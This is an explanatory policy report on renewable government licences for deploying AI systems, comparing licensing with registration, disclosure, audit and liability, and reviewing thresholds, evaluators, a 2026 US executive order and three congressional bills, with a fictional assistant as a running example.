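# Renewable licences for deploying AI systems: evaluation before release and re-evaluation after changes

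## What a renewable deployment licence is

A deployment licence for an AI system is a public authority's permission for a developer to offer that system to users, for a fixed period and on stated conditions. Offering the system without a licence is unlawful. The licence is renewable if the developer can apply for a further period when the first runs out. A developer that does not apply, or that fails the new assessment, has to stop offering the system. Governments already require official permission before new drugs, aircraft types and nuclear reactors can be introduced.

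No jurisdiction appears to run a renewable licensing scheme for general-purpose AI, which can be used for almost any task. The EU AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models but does not require them to get a licence before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the evaluation body in the US Department of Commerce, tests models in cooperation with their developers but cannot forbid a release. The renewable licence is therefore a proposal, although laws in other industries already contain many of its parts.

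In this report, a model is the trained network, in practice a large file of numbers called weights. A system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and user interface, as people use it. The licensing body is the authority that grants, renews, suspends and withdraws licences.

### What happens to a developer who does nothing

In public debate, people often confuse licensing with registration, disclosure, certification, audit and liability. These regimes differ in what happens to a developer that finishes a system but files no papers, publishes no report and invites no outside tests.

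| Regime | What the regime involves | Position of a developer who does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | An application, then a decision by the authority | It may not offer the system |
| Registration | A filing with the government, which needs no verdict | It risks a fine or a ban until it files |
| Disclosure | Information for the public | It risks a penalty, but the system usually stays on sale |
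| Certification | A voluntary assessment against a standard | It goes without the certificate, and perhaps without some customers |
| Audit | A check of the developer's claims or compliance | It risks a penalty if a law requires the audit, and otherwise nothing |
| Liability | Compensation for harm | It pays nothing until someone suffers harm and brings a claim |

Registration is the hardest of these to separate from licensing. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, distinguish the two by what the government does with a filing. Registration is close to a formality that lets officials see who is doing what, while licensing requires officials to review the case and deliberate before anyone may proceed. Many registration schemes also forbid the activity until the filing arrives, so timing alone does not distinguish them. A scheme's name can also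 be misleading. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits, so its registration is effectively a licence. American arms exporters must first register with the State Department, which gives them no right to export, and then apply for a licence.

The penalties in the table are also weaker in practice than on paper. Sponsors of clinical trials in the United States must report their results to a federal database, and late reporting can cost them thousands of dollars a day. Yet Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of the sampled trials broke the reporting rules, and they note that officials have avoided punishing violators. A developer who ignores a registration law may also go unpunished. Licensing does not fix weak enforcement, but it makes the offence easier to prove, since the authority need only show that the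 system is on offer without a licence.

An audit produces a finding, and someone else has to decide what to do about it. New York City requires employers to get bias audits of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the city twice postponed enforcement amid requests to clarify what the audit had to contain. A licensing body can ask for an audit as part of an application, and a bad finding can then keep the system off the market. In the table, "certification" means a voluntary approval, although aviation authorities use the word for a compulsory one.

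Unlike all of these, liability takes effect only after harm has occurred. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces support for licensing to the worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to leave to such rules. A country can have both licensing and liability, and a licensed developer could still face claims for damage.

### Where the idea comes from

Deployment licences are modelled largely on American drug law. In 1937 a US company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year Congress required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Salvador (2024), who retells the episode in *Certified Safe*, points out a weakness in the 1938 law. If the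 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not refuse a drug within 60 days, the drug went on sale. In 1962 Congress lengthened the period to 180 days and added trials of effectiveness. A licensing law has to settle what happens if the regulator does not respond, as well as what happens if the developer submits nothing. Under a deployment licence as defined above, the system stays off the market in both cases.

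The idea reached AI policy in earnest in 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate committee in May, and two senators proposed a framework for it in September. The fullest early treatment was *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by two dozen contributors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It covered frontier models, which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. (The term now usually means any general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.) The paper called for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers were doing, and ways to make developers comply. Licensing was the most demanding way to secure compliance, beyond voluntary certification and penalties after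 the fact. The contributors thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023 and reserved it for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that other approaches could not handle.

A year later, Salvador developed what Anderljung and colleagues had sketched in a few paragraphs into a procedure, taking most of it from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft types. An imaginary Federal AI Administration would oversee any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a level that no model had then reached. The developer would pass through a series of gates, the first before training began. While the model trained, the agency would draw up a list of requirements for that model, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one.

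The list of requirements for approving an aircraft can be exact. For example, a twin-engined aircraft that has climbed to 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%. Salvador wanted similar requirements for AI, such as a maximum rate of harmful output on a named test, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to write a complete list. The aviation model depends on having one, because approval means that an aircraft that meets every item is safe enough to fly.

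Neither design became law or included a renewable licence. In the white paper, a licence would last as long as the developer kept to the standards. Salvador considered regular renewal unnecessary because the frontier moves so fast, and relied on inspections and repeated tests instead. If either design had an expiry date, the same idle developer would have to make a case a year later to keep selling, whereas without one the authority would have to make a case to stop it. Renewal would also mean more work for everyone, and Guha and colleagues warn that frequent renewals would add to the licensing body's load.

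### What the licence covers

Licensing the developer means judging the company's competence, security and record. Occupational licences for doctors and lawyers work this way. A US Senate bill of 2023 would have licensed "dominant" platforms, including some generative AI companies, and required their executives to certify compliance every year. Guha and colleagues observe that size was a poor guide to importance, since OpenAI was relatively obscure until it released ChatGPT.

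Salvador chose to license the model but not the products other companies build on it. One assessment could then cover thousands of products. The drawback is that the same weights can do more in one setting than in another. Further training, better prompts or added software tools can raise a model's capabilities after release, so a model that a regulator judged harmless may later cross the threshold.

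Licensing a use means approving AI for a stated purpose. The FDA does this for medical devices and had approved 950 that used AI by August 2024. Testers know what such a device is for, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model. Guha and colleagues therefore doubt that regulators can set good pre-market standards for such models.

The renewable deployment licence covers the whole AI system, including its filters and tools. Testers can therefore examine what people will use without having to foresee every use. The trade-off is that adding a tool or weakening a filter counts as a change to the licensed product, even when the model's weights stay the same.

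A government could also require licences before deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons for licensing development as well as deployment: thieves can steal a model before its release, developers use models internally and test them on a small scale long before launch, and some models may never go on sale because the developer profits from what they produce. There are precedents in other fields. American builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate before they can test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

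A deployment licence can partly influence how developers train their models. As Smith notes, the licensing body could refuse a licence to a developer that had trained its model insecurely. That threat works only on developers that intend to apply, which excludes companies that keep their models for their own use.

### The life of a licence

Assistant A is a fictional general-purpose assistant with a one-year licence, and its developer updates it every month. In testing before launch, it gave harmful answers to 40 of 2,000 test requests, a failure rate of 2%. This rate does not measure how often its answers do harm in everyday use, because ordinary users ask other things.

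The developer begins with an application that identifies the exact version of the AI system, its intended users and how they will reach it, such as through a website or an API that other companies' software can use. In Salvador's scheme, the developer talks to the regulator before training, to avoid spending months building something it cannot later show to be safe.

The developer submits an evaluation report with its application, explaining what it tested and how, what it found, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Some of the tests are capability evaluations, in which testers try hard to find the most the model can do. Others are safeguard evaluations, which measure how well refusals, filters and access limits prevent harmful use. Assistant A's 2% is a safeguard result. A capability evaluation would assess how much the 40 harmful answers would help someone who meant harm.

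The licensing body checks the report, perhaps with help from an independent evaluator, and decides whether to grant the licence. Salvador proposes giving officials full access to the model and having them repeat a sample of the experiments, and suggests not telling the developer which ones they picked. A developer that falls short of a requirement can alter the model, which means redoing many of the tests, or ask for permission to deploy it more narrowly. A review as slow as those for drugs could fall behind development. The median review of a standard drug application in the United States took 10.1 months in 2018, according to figures cited by Guha and colleagues. At that pace, a developer with a monthly cycle would have built ten newer versions of Assistant A before it got a decision on the first.

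If the answer is yes, the licence sets out what the developer may do. Salvador's form of licence is a deployment card that lists the permitted conditions and makes every other deployment illegal. It might also require security measures, outside monitoring or a procedure for emergency shutdown. The version of the system that passed and its test results become the licensed baseline. For Assistant A, the baseline is the launch version and its 40 failures in 2,000.

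From then on, the developer has to monitor the system in use and report incidents, and officials may inspect. By the last month of its licence, Assistant A has had eleven updates since the baseline. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a light reassessment at regular intervals, for example every three months, and another before any large update. On that timetable, there would be three ordinary updates for each routine check. They did not define "large", and Guha and colleagues also raise as an open question when an update is substantial enough that the developer must apply again. A change that requires a new application is a material change. The FDA has explored letting an initial approval cover a limited set of planned updates, which would spare device makers some of these applications. The general term for a list of such updates, with its tests and limits, is a pre-authorised change plan.

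Before the year ends, the developer of Assistant A applies for renewal with a new report on the version then in use. The licensing body can compare this report with the baseline and apply tests that did not exist a year earlier. If the developer misses the deadline, it must take Assistant A off the market, even if nothing has gone wrong.

The licensing body can also act before the date. It may revoke the licence, or suspend it while it investigates, as the FAA did in effect when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024 until inspectors had examined the aircraft. Either step works only if the developer can withdraw the system. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers keep the legal and technical means to do so at short notice, and avoid uses in which a sudden withdrawal would be dangerous unless strong precautions are in place. A developer that has published its model's weights can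 shut down its own service but cannot recall the copies other people hold.

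## Deciding whether to require a licence, and from whom

A government considering deployment licences has to decide whether any AI system should need permission before release and, if so, which developers must apply. The argument for requiring permission has four premises: some harms AI could cause are severe and hard to reverse, developers know more about their systems than the public does, much of the harm a system does falls on people other than its developer, and evaluators can tell safer systems from more dangerous ones. If any of these is false, a less demanding rule may be enough.

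### The argument for approval before release

Approval before release makes most sense for irreversible harms. In a policy framework for governments, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists four risks whose potential harm it considers severe, difficult to reverse and plausible in the near term: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three.

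Guha and colleagues are sceptical about the biological example. They recall that the announcement of a synthetic life form in 2010 prompted warnings about home-made plagues, which did not come true. They also found that ChatGPT and Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers about pandemic pathogens. If AI adds so little, controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might achieve more. But that comparison is at least two years old, and the evidence on hacking has grown stronger since. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos, because internal tests had shown that it could find and exploit weaknesses in software throughout the digital economy. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, reports this in an article that opposes government vetting. The premise therefore holds for a short list of harms. It does not justify requiring a licence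 to prevent biased or inaccurate answers, which regulators can usually deal with after release.

Licensing is a common response when sellers know more than buyers can find out. Guha and colleagues give the example of a patient who cannot tell before an operation whether an unlicensed doctor will perform it safely. The Mythos case fits this pattern, because Anthropic could test the model before outsiders could. However, developers do not know everything. AEI points out that researchers can measure a drug's fixed chemical properties and risks, but doubts that anyone can assess an AI model in the same way. On its own, a gap in knowledge is also a weak argument for licensing, because a government could close much of it by making developers publish their test results.

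An example illustrates the premise about who bears the cost. Suppose a company worth $5 billion is about to release a system that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $5 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $20 million would be worthwhile for society, but the company would be spending $20 million to avoid an expected loss of no more than $5 million. Competition makes this worse. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law argues that a company whose rivals skip safety steps comes under pressure to skip them too. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for regulation, provides some evidence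 of this kind of retreat. It reports that all three of the leading developers weakened or sidestepped their safety promises within two years. The premise is weaker for smaller harms, because a large company can afford to pay for them.

Most of the disagreement is about whether evaluation works. Carpenter and Ezell, two Harvard researchers, use the term "approval regulation" for a government licence that depends on required experiments. They doubt that a simple version would suit frontier AI, because the regulated product is hard to define exactly and nobody can estimate the odds of some of the harms. Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators can set good standards for a product with no fixed use. They contrast AI with cars, whose crash tests imitate common accidents. At worst, a licence based on poor tests would reassure the public about a dangerous system.

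Supporters can reply that an incomplete test can still be useful. Suppose that 200 systems apply and 10 of them are dangerous. A test that catches 60% of the dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones would stop 6 dangerous systems and hold up 19 safe ones. That is clearly better than tossing a coin, which would stop about 5 dangerous systems and hold up about 95 safe ones. The 19 delays may be justified if the danger is a catastrophe, but not if it is an occasional offensive answer. Current tests have known validity problems, so the case for licensing is strongest where the harm is extreme and testers can measure the relevant ability directly, as they can with hacking.

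### Objections and replies

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues against licensing. He wrote the article in May 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, while the White House was considering whether to make developers prove their systems safe before release. Castro accepts that the concerns about cybersecurity are legitimate, but he regards AI models as information products, closer to publishing than to drugs. The United States has long rejected government approval for publications and instead applies laws against fraud and defamation after publication. The comparison with publishing fits an assistant that writes essays, but it is less convincing for a system that can break into a computer network, where the danger comes from what the system does.

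Delay is a more practical objection. Developers often work in cycles of months, while Castro says the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. A long wait would also keep useful improvements from the public, including some that make systems safer. Recent American practice suggests that a review can be much faster. In June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners. By 8 July, less than six weeks later, it had cleared a broad launch, according to a press report quoted by the Center for American Progress, another think tank. The government has not specified the criteria it applies, so this case does not show that six weeks is enough for a careful review.

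Licensing can also protect companies that already dominate a market. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. They also cite research that links lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state will license health care occupations. If applying for an AI licence cost $20 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it on the application, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.1%. A government can exempt smaller developers, as Anthropic and ARI both propose, but a small company's model may be just as dangerous as a large one's.

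The political objection is harder to answer. Once a company needs permission, officials can delay its products for reasons unrelated to safety. Castro's example is Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could have held up all the company's releases. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects that an AI equivalent of the FDA would punish companies out of political favour.

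Supporters reply that American officials already use much of this power without a licensing law. ARI describes the government's June 2026 restrictions, which affected Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6, as a de facto licensing scheme. Third Way, a centrist think tank that supports mandatory vetting, calls the present arrangement opaque and ad hoc. Even the Cato Institute, which opposes FDA-style approval, complains that the industry has no clear public standard for what makes a model safe. A statute could set written criteria and give developers a right to go to court. Anthropic suggests that the agency should act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an unqualified evaluator, and should hold equally capable models to the same standards. These limits would make abuse easier to challenge but would not fully prevent it, because a developer could lose months of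 sales before winning its case.

Castro's last major objection is that other countries will continue developing AI. American companies would bear the costs of licensing, while anyone could download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, from abroad. Guha and colleagues also expect evasion and note that companies have altered products to avoid export controls. A deployment licence partly answers this objection because it applies to offering a system within the country, so a foreign company that sells there would need one too. American companies would then compete on equal terms at home, though not in countries without licensing. A licence also wouldn't stop someone from running a downloaded copy on their own computer. At best, licensing would make the most dangerous systems harder to get and give defenders time to prepare.

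### Disclosure and liability as alternatives

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to disclose information rather than obtain a licence. Developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the government. The laws cover mass casualties and damage of a billion dollars or more, while other rules cover matters such as privacy and discrimination.

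California first considered a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says the bill would have required safety plans and reasonable care. The state's attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose carelessness led to a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and appointed a group of experts, whose report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 1047's successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

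New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. The governor signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois then passed SB 315, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls nearly identical in its definitions and requirements. Its main addition is an independent auditor, who reviews whether developers comply with their own policies, according to Fortune (2026). California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

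A law of this kind differs from a licence mainly because it holds developers to "their own policies". Suppose it covers Assistant A, which gave harmful answers to 2% of test requests, and the developer's framework permits up to 3%. The developer can publish its result and launch, and an official who thinks 2% is too high cannot use the disclosure law to stop it. If the framework permitted only 1%, the launch would break the developer's own commitment and the state could seek a penalty, though the developer could have changed the framework first. Under a licensing law, the licensing body would decide whether 2% was acceptable, and the developer could not launch Assistant A until the body approved it.

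AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is strong where nobody yet knows what a good rule would be. Transparency also suits harms that become visible gradually, because outsiders can read the reports and press for changes. It is much less useful if a single release could do enormous damage. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) therefore favoured the original New York approach, which would have required reasonable safeguards and given the public some recourse against companies that failed to provide them.

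Liability has an advantage over both because a court looks at harm that has already happened, so nobody has to predict it from a test. The prospect of paying damages also extends to small developers and to uses that thresholds miss. Its weaknesses are that the company may be unable to pay, as in the $5 billion example, and that the cause can be hard to prove. A hacker may have used several models along with ordinary software, and the victim may never learn which ones.

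A government can combine these options. Guha and colleagues observe that licensing laws often make registration or disclosure a condition of approval, because this gives officials better information for their decisions. A government could reasonably require disclosure from all large developers, keep liability for any harm that follows, and require licences only for systems that could cause the few extreme harms that testers can measure.

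### Which developers need a licence

A licensing law needs a threshold that developers can apply before they release anything. The simplest is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers can estimate it in advance, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. The three state laws use 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure the Biden administration introduced in a 2023 executive order. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10<sup>25</sup>, but it creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

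Neither number is a measured boundary between safe and dangerous models. No model on the market had crossed 10<sup>26</sup> when the figure first appeared, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) cites projections by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A licensing body staffed to review a handful of applications would soon receive far more than it could handle.

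Compute thresholds also miss some capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. The o1 models did better when given more time to work on a question, which uses computing after training rather than during it. Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, to give it many of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the computing.

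Even counting the operations is difficult. A developer's final training run might take 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, failed attempts another 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and a separate model might use 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> to write the training data. The final run is below California's threshold, but the total of 1.15 × 10<sup>26</sup> is above it. As Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, lawmakers would have to settle many such questions in detail, and developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

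Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate large companies, identified by measures such as annual spending on AI research. Anthropic's proposal combines the two approaches. It covers developers whose models require more than 10<sup>25</sup> training operations and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic designed this threshold for testing and disclosure duties, with several options for blocking unsafe models, but a licensing law could use the same one. The table applies it to five fictional developers, alongside California's threshold for its strictest duties, which combines 10<sup>26</sup> operations with $500 million in revenue. The table assumes all the developers' revenue comes from AI.

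| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Revenue | Research spending | Anthropic's threshold | California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of Assistant A | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $600 million | $700 million | Covered | Covered |
| Developer of a smaller model | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $600 million | $700 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with nothing on sale | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | None | $1.5 billion | Covered | Not covered |
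| Start-up | 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $100 million | $800 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company that distils larger models | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $900 million | $1.2 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

The start-up's training run is as large as that of Assistant A's developer, but the start-up needs no licence because it has less money. If its sales passed $500 million, it would need a licence for the same model. The distilling company has plenty of money but needs no licence because its training runs are small. Anthropic's threshold is thus a reasonable way to find large developers, including the laboratory with no sales, which a revenue test alone would miss. It is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular model is. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) instead requires both 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year,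 which would probably include the start-up but leave out the developer of the smaller model.

Anthropic and ARI both expect that a capability threshold may eventually be better. Such a threshold would cover, for example, models that can carry out a serious cyberattack. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether it needs a licence. A law could use computing and spending to decide who must test, and the test results to decide who must apply. Legislators would also have to choose between a fixed and a relative standard. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, which keeps the number of regulated models small. But under a relative standard, a model that can help someone build a weapon could stop being regulated when better models appear, even though it would still be dangerous.

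Developers have to know what the threshold is. An American executive order of June 2026 uses a classified threshold to define which models the government may preview, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. That may work for a voluntary programme, but a developer cannot reliably obey a licensing law if it cannot tell whether the law applies.

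#### Use, internal deployment and open weights

Rules on how AI is used work best as an addition to a frontier licence, for lawful uses in areas such as medicine and lending. Some critics would regulate uses instead of the most powerful models. Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing those of frontier models. A hospital regulator knows more about diagnosis than an AI licensing body would, and can examine a system where doctors use it. But use-based rules burden the many businesses that adopt AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this can be just as onerous as regulating models. Such rules also do little to stop criminals, who will not apply for permission to use a model in an attack.

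A licence that covers only systems offered to users leaves out internal deployment. ARI says there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous capability thresholds during internal use, and it defines deployment to include that use. Anthropic would require developers to publish a risk report every six months that covers any internal models substantially riskier than those they offer externally. Requiring a full licence for internal use would be awkward because employees have to use a model to test it. A law could exempt controlled testing and require permission once the model starts doing regular work, such as writing the company's software.

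If a developer releases a model's weights openly, copies outside its control will still work after the licence expires. The licensing body would therefore have to treat the first approval as final and assume that some people will remove the safeguards. But a strict rule against open release could lose some of its benefits. Guha and colleagues point out that outside users can find flaws that the developer missed, as they have in cybersecurity.

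A threshold based on who trained the model also does not cover companies that offer other people's open-weight models as an online service. These companies may have trained nothing, yet they offer the public a complete system. If the law required hosts as well as original developers to hold a licence, the authority could at least control large commercial services, including those that run foreign models. It would still have no practical way to license every person who runs a model at home.

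## Choosing who decides, with what powers and staff

A licensing law has to settle who tests the systems, who decides whether the results are good enough, and who can stop a release. One agency can do all of this, or legislators can divide the work, for example by having private firms run the tests, officials make the decisions, and courts hear appeals.

### Agencies, private evaluators, standards bodies and courts

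In the simplest design, the developer of Assistant A would give a government agency access to the system, and the agency would run its own tests and grant or refuse the licence. The testers would have no customers to please, and they could use classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that private firms lack. They could also compare systems from every developer. However, specialists can usually earn far more at the companies they would be testing, and an agency under political control can be used to reward friends and punish critics.

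Another design leaves the testing to private firms that the government approves. American bills call such a firm an independent verification organisation (IVO). *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill published by the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defines an IVO as an organisation that holds a government licence, so the evaluator needs a licence even though the AI system does not. Supporters think private firms can keep up with the technology better than officials. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, calls for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results. Competition could make evaluators faster and more skilled, but also more lenient, because the developer chooses which one to hire.

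The choice between government and private evaluators depends partly on how many developers the law covers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and suggests that at that scale government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private evaluation industry built from nothing. The case for private evaluators would be stronger if a law covered hundreds of developers.

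Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry. A precedent in finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. A similar AI body could draw on the companies' own experts and revise its test methods every few months. It would be less suited to deciding whether a particular system may go on sale, because its members compete with one another. They could agree on a standard that all of them already meet, or on one that a newcomer cannot afford. In a licensing scheme, the body would probably be most useful for writing tests that a public authority then adopts.

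Courts are the most independent of the four from the industry and the president. A judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can order a company to stop. But courts have no laboratories for testing AI systems, and they can act only when someone brings a case. Even if a state attorney general learned about a dangerous system on the day of its launch, people could be using it for weeks before a court ruled. Courts are therefore a poor substitute for a licensing body, though well placed to check its decisions.

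### The executive order and the unpublished framework

The United States already has an arrangement for testing models before release, based on a presidential order instead of a statute. Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary programme in which developers give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release. Nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to a disclaimer in the order quoted by the Center for American Progress. The order therefore gives officials time to examine a model but no power to refuse it.

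Ten days later the Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, and by the end of the month OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early August the administration reportedly finished the detailed framework the order called for, but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

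Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, which argues that these steps together create a licensing system, though none does so alone. In practice, he argues, the administration decides what standards a model has to meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. The export controls on Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they declined to cooperate. OpenAI's behaviour fits this account, since Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned to open access at once. But OpenAI might have agreed to the same request without any threat.

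The arrangement is still not a true licence, because a developer that ignores the framework breaks no published law. But the practical difference may be small if the government can remove the model the following week. The developer also lacks protections that a licensing statute would normally give it, such as written criteria, a deadline for the decision, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal.

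The secrecy creates risks for people outside the industry too. Conner imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model as a "trusted partner" before an election while refusing the Democrats. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published rules. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He asks Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president.

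The White House's task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have responded with three bills that would give federal oversight a statutory basis. All three would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ most in what they require before a developer can launch a model.

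| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Newly announced Senate bill | Discussion draft | Revised version of a July bill |
| Permission before release | Required | Not required, but the model has to meet federal safety standards | Not required, and no binding federal safety standards |
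| Who tests or verifies | IVOs | Government evaluators inside the companies | IVOs |
| How the government blocks a model | It withholds approval | The Commerce Secretary forbids the release | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a true licence. Schiff announced it on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, and Hashim and colleagues describe it as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Requiring a licence would make a large difference if the regulator fell behind. If nobody had finished examining Assistant A by its planned launch date, the developer would have to wait under MONITOR, but under the SAFE AI Act it could launch once the required testing was over, unless the Commerce Secretary stepped in.

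Of the three, Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, even though it has no general approval requirement. Government evaluators would test models before release and also before companies used them internally, a stage that an ordinary deployment licence doesn't cover. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer increased its models' capabilities and require human oversight of its research, so it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. A licence for a finished system could not easily do that, because the research happens before there is anything to license.

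SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Its weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. Even if Congress had passed the draft on 2 December 2026, the day Targeted News Service carried the release, most of its rules would not have applied until June 2028, by which time Assistant A would have had 18 monthly updates.

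FRONTIER leaves developers the most freedom. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July with four other members from both parties. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The original version set different duties by company size. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the July text, the bill covered developers with more than $50 million in revenue and treated those with more than $5 billion as very large. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says an IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, while an auditor would check only whether a large developer was following its own framework.

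Assistant A's developer, with annual revenue of $600 million, would have counted as large, so an auditor would only have compared the assistant's 2% rate of harmful answers with the developer's own limit. A company with annual revenue of $6 billion would have had to convince an IVO that its limit was adequate.

PolicyRisk says the emergency power in the July version let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violating such an order could cost up to $10 million and lead to criminal charges. For ordinary violations, the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day. Because the Secretary would need evidence of an imminent risk before acting, this kind of power is more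 useful against a danger officials already know about than for a system nobody has examined closely.

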